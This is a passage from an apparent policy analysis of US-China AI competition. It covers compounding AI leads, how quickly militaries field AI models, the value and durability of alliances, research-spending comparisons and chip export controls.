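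The calculation assumes that both sides have the same staff and chips and that each uses only its own models. The leader normally has more staff and chips, so it can pull ahead through greater resources alone. A follower that can buy access to the leader's model gets some of the same help with its research. Cunningham and colleagues also list several bottlenecks that could weaken the feedback, including a shortage of compute for experiments, which Chinese developers already face.

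In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar condition using a number, R, that works like the reproduction number of a disease. R depends on how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one generation of models to the next if R is above one and fades if R is below one. In the basic version of the model, extra spending speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that a lead is compounding. A gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, so with an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an initial edge would grow by at most half every six months.

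Burtsev then extends the model so that improvements spread between developers. The industry as a whole can have an R above one even when every company's own R is below one, because each company builds on the others' advances. In that case, AI progress would accelerate without any single company having a self-reinforcing lead. Burtsev did not fit the model to data, so we can't use it to determine which case applies now.

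Diffusion would also limit a compounding lead. In the simple equation for the gap, the follower absorbs a fixed share of the gap, δ, each month, so the lag can't settle above 1/δ months however fast the leader accelerates. That limit is about 14 months when δ is 0.073, and 27 months when δ is half that. The limit holds only if δ stays constant, and a leader that kept its best models and methods in-house could lower δ considerably.

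Even a constant lag would matter more during an acceleration. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 15 months to cover the first half of the range between automating AI engineering and surpassing human scientists in every field, and only about three months to cover the second half. A follower that stayed six months behind would not yet be halfway when the leader finished.

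## From a copied model to a working military capability

A military gains little from a new model until its soldiers can use it. In the United States, security approval for one new system can take 12 to 18 months, about twice the average time by which Chinese models trail American ones, so a US laboratory's lead can disappear before soldiers can use its model. The US military has moved faster with AI for office work, and in one case its staff got a new model eight weeks after commercial customers. China's military is asking suppliers for tools built on DeepSeek and other domestic models, but public records don't show how many of these tools it uses.

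### What an armed force needs besides a model

During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, to help choose targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an intelligence official's figures for the system's effect. Staff had processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI, raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

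The Claude model was reportedly 20 months old, so a force with a newer model but no system like Maven would probably have gained much less. But the figures include all targets processed, whether or not they were correctly identified, and Steckler notes that faster targeting did not bring strategic success.

Turning a model into a system like this takes several things that a follower can't download:

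- Computing in the field. Ships, aircraft and forward bases can't count on a connection to a distant data centre. The best object-recognition models that run on small onboard computers do about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.
- Usable data. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI programme described the Army's data as scattered and unlabelled. Vendors often keep the rights to data from the systems they sell, so the Pentagon can't always train AI on records of its own operations.
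- Connections to weapons and command networks, which security officials have to approve.
- Trained people. A newly hired engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance.
- Doctrine, meaning agreed ways of fighting. During the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.
- Testing. The latest public results for Maven date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts managed 84%, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

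### Two theories of military imitation

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) compares aircraft carriers, battleship fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing to explain why some militaries copy an innovation and others don't. It argues that adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies operate them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but long-established groups with their own ways of fighting, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it up.

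Open-weight models greatly reduce the financial cost of adopting AI, because a military still has to pay for computers to run a model but no longer has to train one. The main obstacle is then organisational change. By Horowitz's reasoning, the quickest adopters should be forces with few settled habits or an urgent need, rather than the richest ones.

The US Army's experience with drones fits this. In 2014 it began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took longer to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, blames a culture that treated drones as accessories for pilots and rewarded officers for reporting success.

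In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to copy because they have grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China had much more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with the help of cyber-espionage. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a small flaw in one can spoil the whole aircraft. Experienced teams carry much of the knowledge of how to avoid such flaws in their heads, rather than in documents that a spy could steal.

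This explanation doesn't fit a finished AI model, because a copy of its weights performs exactly like the original on suitable hardware, while someone who steals a drawing of a jet engine still has to work out how to build it. The explanation fits Maven much better, because engineers have to connect such a system to one military's sensors, databases and weapons. It also fits the Emirati and South Korean developers who had open weights but lacked the experience to build a frontier model. Software can therefore be among the easiest military technologies to copy or among the hardest, depending on how many other systems it has to work with.

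### The atomic bomb and the cheap drone

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb with the help of spies in the American programme. Dotterrer's comparison for the Modern War Institute relies instead on the small number of nuclear states. Dotterrer counts nine countries that have ever built a bomb, but this leaves out South Africa, which built an arsenal and later dismantled it.

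The scarce materials that Dotterrer emphasises did matter, but Germany and Japan have long had the industry to build a bomb. They have relied on American protection instead, and signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The small number of nuclear states therefore makes the bomb look harder to copy than it is. For a contest between two great powers, the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American bomb are a more useful guide, and they show that even tight control over materials may not delay a determined rival for long.

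Cheap drones need no rare materials, yet the United States took almost as long to copy one. Russia began firing Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in autumn 2022. Steckler reports that the American company SpektreWorks reverse-engineered the Shahed, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 and had its version, LUCAS, in combat less than a year later. SpektreWorks may have had as few as 15 employees. About three and a half years passed between Russia's first use of the Shahed and LUCAS's first combat. Most of that time came before the contract, because the United States was slow to decide that it wanted the weapon.

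Copying is much faster at the front in Ukraine. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since done so in as little as two weeks. Russia gained an early advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so can't be electronically jammed. Senior Ukrainian officials at first resisted these drones as too crude, but demand from the front changed their minds. Both countries use the same Nvidia processors for onboard AI, and Russia buys its processors through unofficial dealers.

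This speed depends on cheap equipment and a high tolerance for failure. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." Militaries also still need skilled pilots. New drone pilots need about three months to become minimally effective, and one analyst attributes at least 80% of a mission's success to the pilot. AI may make that skill less important. A 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. If AI replaces much of the pilot's skill, rivals will be able to copy drone warfare even faster.

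### Dotterrer's case for fielding speed

Dotterrer thinks nobody can hoard AI ideas, and so focuses on what remains scarce: computing power, skilled people and an organisation able to adopt each new model quickly. Dotterrer sees the United States as strong but vulnerable in all three. The United States has over 4,000 data centres and China has roughly 400, but China has more than twice as much electricity-generating capacity. The US Army trains officers in machine learning, yet those who complete the programme have worse promotion prospects than their peers. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to move commercial technology into its armed forces quickly.

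A simple sum gives an idea of what fielding speed is worth. Suppose China's best model reaches a given capability some months after America's. China's forces will then have that capability later than American forces by:

model lag + China's fielding delay − America's fielding delay

Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones at seven months. At that lag, if American forces field a model two months after its release, they stay at least five months ahead, even if China's forces field the equivalent Chinese model the day it comes out. If American fielding takes 18 months, China's forces are ahead whenever theirs takes less than 11. This assumes that both sides use the models equally well, but it shows why cutting a year from approvals can matter more than the whole seven-month lead.

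Dotterrer also argues that applied engineering, unlike research, stays within the organisation that does it. If so, a good fielding system would itself be slow to copy, for the reasons Gilli and Gilli give, which is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on speed in the essay's title. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, take a similar position. They accept that technology alone can't give a lasting edge and want the Pentagon to build a permanent infrastructure for adapting equipment during a war.

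The record of slow adoption supports Dotterrer's view that fielding is the bottleneck, but it gives little reason to expect the United States to be faster than its rivals. In 2023 the Biden administration launched the Replicator Initiative to field thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were a model that cost about $100,000 each, while many Ukrainian drones cost under $1,000. In a July 2026 review of major weapon programmes, the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, said that earlier reforms to speed up delivery had left a "status quo of slow, linear development approaches".

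The argument is weakest on testing. Dotterrer counts each week of testing as a week in which rivals catch up. But in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew, after their operators had learned to trust the automatic mode. Kane and Chaudhry argue that skipping tests can slow adoption, because soldiers stop using systems they don't trust. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, but the warship captain's delayed update is an example of the problem they describe.

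### How the American 30-day rule has gone

In a memo on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered its AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. The department made this a main criterion for buying models and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

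The clearest test of the rule so far is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to about three million military and civilian staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Google's next leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, became generally available there eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). That delay was nearly twice the target, although some staff had used a preview version for several weeks.

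Other companies' models took longer. In June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil in early July (*ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

Claude did not join the Pentagon's generative AI portal. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that these actions were illegal. A country can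 thus have the world's strongest models and still keep one of them from its own armed forces. A military that uses open-weight models doesn't need the developer's continuing consent.

Eight weeks still seems a great improvement on the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud (Forecast International, *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, 2026). But GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, which is much easier to approve. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, which widens the choice of models but doesn't show how quickly new versions reach those networks.

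More than 1.6 million staff had used the platform within six months, according to the Department of War (2026). That number includes people who use it only for paperwork. Deeper changes seem to require engineers on site. One team worked in a tent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and built an AI agent that cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

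The harder projects have gone less well. The January memo listed seven priority projects, including drone swarms and AI for managing battles, and called for first demonstrations within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the July deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of department officials in which nobody reported getting security approval for a system in under six months. According to the military communications association AFCEA (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called it "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go".

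The Pentagon has also reduced its capacity to check what it buys. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by about half, according to Kane and Chaudhry, or by nearly three quarters, according to Steckler. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February.

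KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes what officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects told the GAO. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

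### What China's military is buying

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its requests to suppliers, known as tenders. A Reuters investigation found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025). In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, so parts of the PLA were trying to buy the technology within months.

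Later evidence points to wider interest. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that researchers at Georgetown's CSET reviewed three years of procurement documents and found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In March 2026 DataExa, a PLA supplier, launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw, according to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work.

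Some American analysts conclude that China fields AI faster than the United States. The U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* argues that American procurement can't match the pace China achieves through military-civil fusion. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, describes how the PLA embraces prototypes and short purchasing timelines.

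The documents show that the PLA wants commercial models and asks suppliers for them promptly, but not whether those requests produced working systems. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products it found had been built, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the extent of China's deployment is a state secret. Plans can mislead, since Replicator would look like a success if outsiders judged the United States only by its plans. The documents also don't give China's fielding delay, the number most needed for the sum above, so nobody can say from public evidence which military turns models into capability faster.

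### Whether allies speed fielding or slow it

Buying a finished system from an ally can save years. The United States had been developing Maven since 2017 when NATO bought a version from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from stating the requirement and was among the fastest in its history. That covers only the purchase. NATO's members still have to connect their own forces and data, and the purchase doesn't show how well the system works across them.

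Sharing technology that is still in development has been slower. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact in September 2021. At a trial in Britain in April 2023, they exchanged AI models for recognising targets and retrained them while drones were in flight. The United States did not exempt most of its defence trade with the other two from export licences until September 2024, 17 months after the trial, and it kept some sensitive technologies under licence.

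Training and maintenance can delay the use of even a mature weapon. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could receive F-16 fighters, but the first didn't arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Software avoids some of these delays, but in joint operations each country's automatic systems have to recognise the others' forces, or they may fire on them. One of the aircraft that US Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 was British.

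The United States can also receive help from other countries. In the first round of a Pentagon drone competition with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner Skycutter came first with 99.3 points out of 100, over ten points ahead of the runner-up. Judges scored the drones partly on ease of use and speed of production, which SkyFall had learned in wartime. Ukraine has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so the clearest sign that other countries can help it field military technology faster comes partly from outside its formal alliances.

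## The case for alliances as a lasting advantage

The United States spends about as much on research as China does. Together with the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Britain, it spends about twice as much as China, which has no comparable group of rich partners to recruit. The network is therefore very hard to copy. It may still not give a lasting advantage, because China can build at home some of what it lacks, and because the larger total helps only when the allies act together.

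### Production and markets

Campbell and Doshi put industrial capacity first. Their coalition consists of the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and South Korea. The coalition's economy is more than three times as large as China's at market exchange rates, and more than twice as large after adjusting for local prices. It makes about half of the world's manufactured goods, compared with about a third for China and 15% for the United States alone.

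Campbell and Doshi want the members to produce weapons together and put up shared barriers against Chinese goods. They argue that protecting only the American market would achieve little, because Chinese companies could still push American companies out of other markets and deprive them of the sales they need to stay competitive. Japanese and South Korean shipyards, which are two to three times as productive as American ones, could help rebuild the US Navy.

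In manufacturing, China may not need a group of its own to match the coalition. Campbell and Doshi cite a United Nations projection that China's share of world manufacturing output will reach 45% by 2030. Their coalition now makes about three quarters of everything manufactured outside China. If it kept that proportion, its share of world output would fall to about 41%, below China's. Doshi gave the projection as about 40% in an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, and at that level the coalition would keep a small lead. Either way, the coalition could lose most of its large manufacturing advantage within a few years.

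### How a central position becomes power

Control of scarce inputs doesn't depend on size. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* how a country gains power from a central place in a network. Money, data and goods travel between nodes, such as banks or computers. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most links, because a service is worth more when more people use it. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that almost everyone relies on. A better product isn't enough to displace a hub, because no customer wants to leave unless many others do too.

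One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it, and it had competitors, including a system from the bank now called Citibank. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks that founded it wanted cheaper and safer messages and did not plan to create a tool of foreign policy.

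A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it also needs the right laws and agencies. The United States collected vast amounts of foreign internet data because so much traffic passed through American companies, but it had no institutions for making those companies shut other countries out. With SWIFT, the United States and its allies could do both, as long as they agreed.

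Allied agreement matters even more in AI hardware, because the main hubs are in several countries. American law doesn't govern a Dutch or Taiwanese factory as directly as an American one, so Washington needs those governments' help or has to pressure them.

The theory fits payments better than chipmaking. China would have to persuade thousands of foreign banks to switch in order to replace SWIFT, but it could replace a Dutch chipmaking machine just by building one that works, because its own factories would buy it. How long the chipmaking chokepoint lasts therefore depends on how quickly Chinese engineers learn.

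Using a chokepoint also gives the target a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman report that China's government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after the United States decided to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its suppliers. They expected other targets to isolate themselves, build alternatives or look for chokepoints of their own. China later found one in rare earths.

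### Intelligence, talent, standards and bases

About 97% of internet traffic between continents travels through some 300 cables. The United States is at the centre of these flows, which gives its intelligence agencies what one former director called a "home game". European agencies lacked this position and relied heavily on the United States to share what it found. Allies in turn provide listening posts and knowledge of their own regions. China can lay cables and launch satellites, but it would need much longer to find foreign agencies willing to trust it with their secrets.

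Sharing data could also improve AI directly. Security and defence software improves with more data on threats and on its own performance, as The Cipher Brief points out. Several countries' networks face a wider range of attacks than one country's. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020), a CSET report on cooperation in AI, proposed that allies also pool less sensitive data, such as weather records and video from self-driving cars. China has plenty of data from its own population, so the allies' advantage would lie more in variety than in volume.

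Skilled people take time to win over because they settle where they work. In 2023, 55% of the foreign-born science and engineering workers in the United States were naturalised citizens and another 21% were permanent residents, according to NCSES, the US government's science statistics centre. A rival can offer higher salaries within a year, but persuading people to move their families takes longer. This advantage owes little to alliances, because many of these workers come from India and China. Imbrie and colleagues listed India first among the best partners for developing AI talent.

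Common standards can lock in an advantage, as SWIFT does. Once companies have designed products around one set of rules for testing or connecting AI systems, switching to another is expensive unless everyone switches together. But Chinese companies can usually build to a published standard too, so standards exclude a rival only if the allies write rules its products can't meet.

Military bases are the hardest of these assets to copy, because any bases China built would be in different places from the American ones in Japan and the Philippines. But a host government can end the arrangement. The Philippine Senate rejected a new base treaty in 1991, and American forces had left their large bases there by the end of 1992. They returned later on a smaller scale, after the Philippines grew more worried about China.

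Imbrie and colleagues grouped their AI proposals into ten projects and chose partners for each based on what those countries could contribute and how closely their interests matched America's. For controlling chip hardware, they named Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands. Of these, only South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are US treaty allies, so an AI strategy can't rely on treaties alone.

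### Research spending, alone and together

Research spending shows how much the case for alliances depends on which countries take part. The United States and China each spent about $1 trillion in 2024, after adjusting for local prices (OECD, 2026). The European Union spent $0.6 trillion, and the remaining members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent $0.7 trillion.

The OECD isn't an alliance. It includes neutral Switzerland and leaves out Taiwan. The table therefore uses country figures from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, to build up a coalition one step at a time. The last column assumes that China's spending keeps growing by 8.2% a year, the 2025 rate in Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), and that every coalition grows by 2.6%, the OECD-wide rate for 2024. If a coalition starts at R times China's level, the number of years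 until China draws level is:

years = ln(R) / ln(1.082 / 1.026)

| Coalition | Research spending in 2024 (China = 100) | Years until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | About 100 | Already level |
| United States and Japan | 124 | 4 |
| Plus South Korea and Britain | 151 | 8 |
| Plus the European Union | 206 | 14 |
| Plus India | 216 | 14 to 15 |

With the European Union, the coalition's lead lasts 14 years, which easily meets the test of a durable advantage. With Japan as the only partner, it lasts four years. India adds less than a year, although nearly every American plan for a coalition includes it.

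The growth rates are the weakest part of this calculation. China's figure is not adjusted for inflation, though its inflation was close to zero that year. Some large companies are also increasing their research spending much faster than 2.6%. IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reports that 60 of the world's largest corporate research spenders raised their budgets by 13.9% in the first half of 2026, with Nvidia, Meta and Samsung growing fastest. If total spending in the coalition including the European Union grew by 5% a year, its lead would last 24 years. But governments have little say over what these companies study, and government research budgets are shrinking, with the US budget falling by 7.8% after inflation in 2025.

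The comparison also depends on the choice of prices. At market exchange rates, the United States spends twice as much as China even without its allies. Local prices are a better guide for researchers' salaries, but exchange rates are better for anything China has to import, such as advanced chips.

Adding up national budgets also assumes that no two countries pay for the same work and that all of them share the results. In the interview with Schneider, Doshi made a related distinction between size and scale, the ability to turn size into results. By that definition, the coalition does not yet have scale. Campbell and Doshi concede that its advantages will "remain largely theoretical" unless its members coordinate.

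### How long alliances last

Political scientists have tested the durability of alliances with records of treaties going back to 1816. Kurt Gaubatz's *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996) found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances. Brett Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007) found that governments were more likely to break alliances early when circumstances had changed since the signing, for example when a member had gained or lost power, and that democracies were less likely to break them. Both findings about democracies favour America's network, whose core members are democracies, but the shift in power towards China is the kind of change that puts alliances at risk.

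A treaty can last for decades and still fail when a member needs it. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), by Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, found that allies did what they had promised 74.5% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. An earlier estimate of 27% counted allies as reliable only if they fought together, even when their treaty promised something else, such as neutrality. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, extended the record to 2003 and found a rate of 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards.

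The low recent figure probably makes alliances look worse than they are. Rivals tend not to attack a country whose allies they expect to fight, so the strongest alliances are seldom tested. No state has invaded the home territory of a NATO member in Europe or North America since the alliance began in 1949, and the 22% doesn't include that success. These studies also don't cover promises to withhold technology, which cost an ally sales every year, even in peacetime.

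The United States has also ended an alliance itself because its interests changed. Its defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed in 1980 after 25 years, once Washington had recognised the government in Beijing, although Taiwan still wanted protection.

### The costs of having allies

Chivvis, Zhu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Legacy or Liability?*, a Carnegie Endowment audit of US alliances, against treating an alliance's long life as proof of its value, because durability "may simply reflect habit". They rated seven treaty allies as very important, somewhat important or not important in each of eight areas of competition with China, including technology controls, chip production, minerals and military support. They accept that these ratings are subjective. They also considered each ally's willingness to help and the risk that it would draw the United States into a war.

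Japan came out best because it can help in all eight areas, is very important in seven, and poses little risk. South Korea makes chips but has been reluctant to use its military or economic power against China, and defending it could lead to war with North Korea. France, Germany and Britain can help with technology and diplomacy but can do little militarily in Asia. The Philippines is usefully located but has little technology, and its dispute with China in the South China Sea could turn violent. On these ratings, most of the allies that matter most for AI are not among those most likely to drag the United States into a war, with South Korea the main exception.

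Sceptics of the entanglement risk reply that allies have pulled the United States into unwanted conflicts only a handful of times in recent decades. Chivvis and colleagues doubt that this record is a safe guide, because if American power declines relative to that of its rivals, those rivals may provoke more crises and Washington may take greater risks to prove it will keep its promises. They also point out that each extra ally brings another commitment but adds less to a network that is already resilient.

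### Whether allies will act together

Allies have interests besides competing with China. Germany's carmakers have invested heavily there. In 2005 the European Union proposed lifting its arms embargo on China, and in 2015 the Obama administration failed to stop allies from joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank led by Beijing. Campbell and Doshi's own history includes a similar plan that failed. In the late nineteenth century, some British thinkers hoped to match larger rivals by binding Canada, Australia and other colonies more closely to Britain, but the colonies went their own way despite the shared monarch and language.

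The Diplomat's *How the US Could Undermine Its Biggest Advantage Over China* responds to this objection by arguing that allies could disagree on some points without breaking the alliance, which made it more durable than the Soviet bloc's rigid Warsaw Pact. Most allies also kept the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, and Japan and the Netherlands limited chip-related exports to China. The freedom to disagree helps an alliance survive, but it is less useful when a policy needs everyone's participation, as with an export ban that a single large supplier can undo by staying out.

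Trade disputes may do more lasting harm. In CSET's survey of officials from more than a dozen allies and partners, published in 2020, 80% said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. In early 2025, after President Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, 46% of Danes polled said they saw the United States as a threat, slightly more than said the same of North Korea. Campbell and Doshi warn of a "Gorbachev moment", in which a great power discovers too late that its partners are ready to leave.

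Doshi replies that the system also survived the "Nixon shock" of 1971, when the United States took the dollar off gold, and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed a main reason for having allies. He expects shared needs to hold the group together, because Europe may rely more on American buyers as its exports to China fall, and allies that rearm still want American weapons. At a February 2026 meeting on minerals attended by 54 countries, Vice President JD Vance called for a trading bloc of allies and partners. These are good reasons to expect the treaties to survive, but weaker reasons to expect allies to make new sacrifices for America, since dependence on a supplier they no longer trust also gives them a motive to find another.

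AI may strain alliances. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that poorer allies may not be able to afford the data and computing that AI needs, which makes it harder for allies to share the burden and connect their forces. Faster combat leaves less time for allied governments to consult, and an enemy can use AI to spread mistrust between them. Imbrie and colleagues suggest common standards for military software as a partial remedy, but accept that relying on allies always brings some inefficiency and compromise.

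### Why China prefers partnerships

Chinese leaders reject alliances partly because of concerns that Chivvis and colleagues share. According to The Diplomat, the leaders fear that formal commitments would limit their freedom of action or draw them into other countries' conflicts. China's alliance with the Soviet Union fell apart in the 1960s, and its only formal ally today is North Korea. The Chinese government's *Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) calls for "partnership over alliance" and presents rival blocs as a source of insecurity for everyone.

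China relies instead on its own size. Its research spending reached 2.8% of its economy in 2025, above the OECD average for the first time, Xinhua reports. Beijing can set a national industrial plan without needing dozens of other governments to agree, although companies do more than three quarters of the research spending. China is also the largest trading partner of about 120 countries, which gives it influence without promising to defend them. This approach can attract even US allies, some of which joined China's development bank in 2015.

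Campbell and Doshi answer that the coalition they propose would be a bigger trading partner than China for almost every country if it acted as one. They also think China is building its own bloc with Russia, Iran and North Korea. China has helped rebuild Russia's arms industry, and North Korea has sent troops to fight in Europe. These partners can add to China's military power, but none makes the advanced chips or chipmaking machines that Chinese AI companies need. China has to develop those itself or get them from countries in America's network.

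## Chip controls as a test of what allies can deny a rival

No country makes advanced AI chips on its own. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each control a step in production that China can't yet match. Since 2022 the United States, with varying help from the others, has restricted what China can buy from these companies. The controls have helped keep the total computing power of the chips produced by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, below 4% of Nvidia's. They have been less effective at keeping Chinese companies from using foreign chips, which those companies have smuggled, stockpiled and rented.

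### Who controls each step

Nvidia designs its chips in California, using software mostly from American companies. It has no factories, so TSMC in Taiwan prints the designs onto silicon wafers. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the most advanced kind. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that record the pattern, and Tokyo Electron makes the machines that apply them. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the tools that build up and etch each layer.

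An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and Micron in the United States makes most of the rest. A rival can't make a competitive chip unless it masters every step.

### Why extreme ultraviolet lithography is hard to copy

Printing finer circuits requires light with a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) at 193 nanometres, while ASML's most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres. The EUV machines produce this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. One pulse flattens each droplet, and the next turns it into a plasma that emits EUV.

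Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The mirrors also have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, and ASML gets all of them from one German company, Zeiss.

ASML had an EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with EUV did not go on sale until 2019. Much of the knowledge belongs to its suppliers, including Trumpf, the German maker of the laser, so a rival has to copy a network of companies as well as a machine. Gilli and Gilli's argument about fighter aircraft applies here, since a small flaw in any part can ruin the whole machine.

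China is already trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and precise optics were still a major problem. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI judged that Chinese efforts to build advanced lithography machines would probably not succeed until after 2030. China may need less time than ASML did, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have used it.

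### How the controls developed

Under pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has withheld permission to sell EUV machines to China since 2019. This was the first important allied restriction, and it came before the better-known American rules. In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, which forced TSMC to drop one of its largest customers.

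In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, along with many tools for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands acted later, although the Atlantic Council describes the US rules as coordinated with them. Japan began controlling 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began controlling the better deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines that September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up, and they kept buying the older machines that remained legal. China's share of machine sales at the Dutch company ASML rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 41% in 2024.

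Washington tightened the chip limits in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to comply with the first ones. It extended the limits to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. A year later it partly reversed course, saying it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell there before. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

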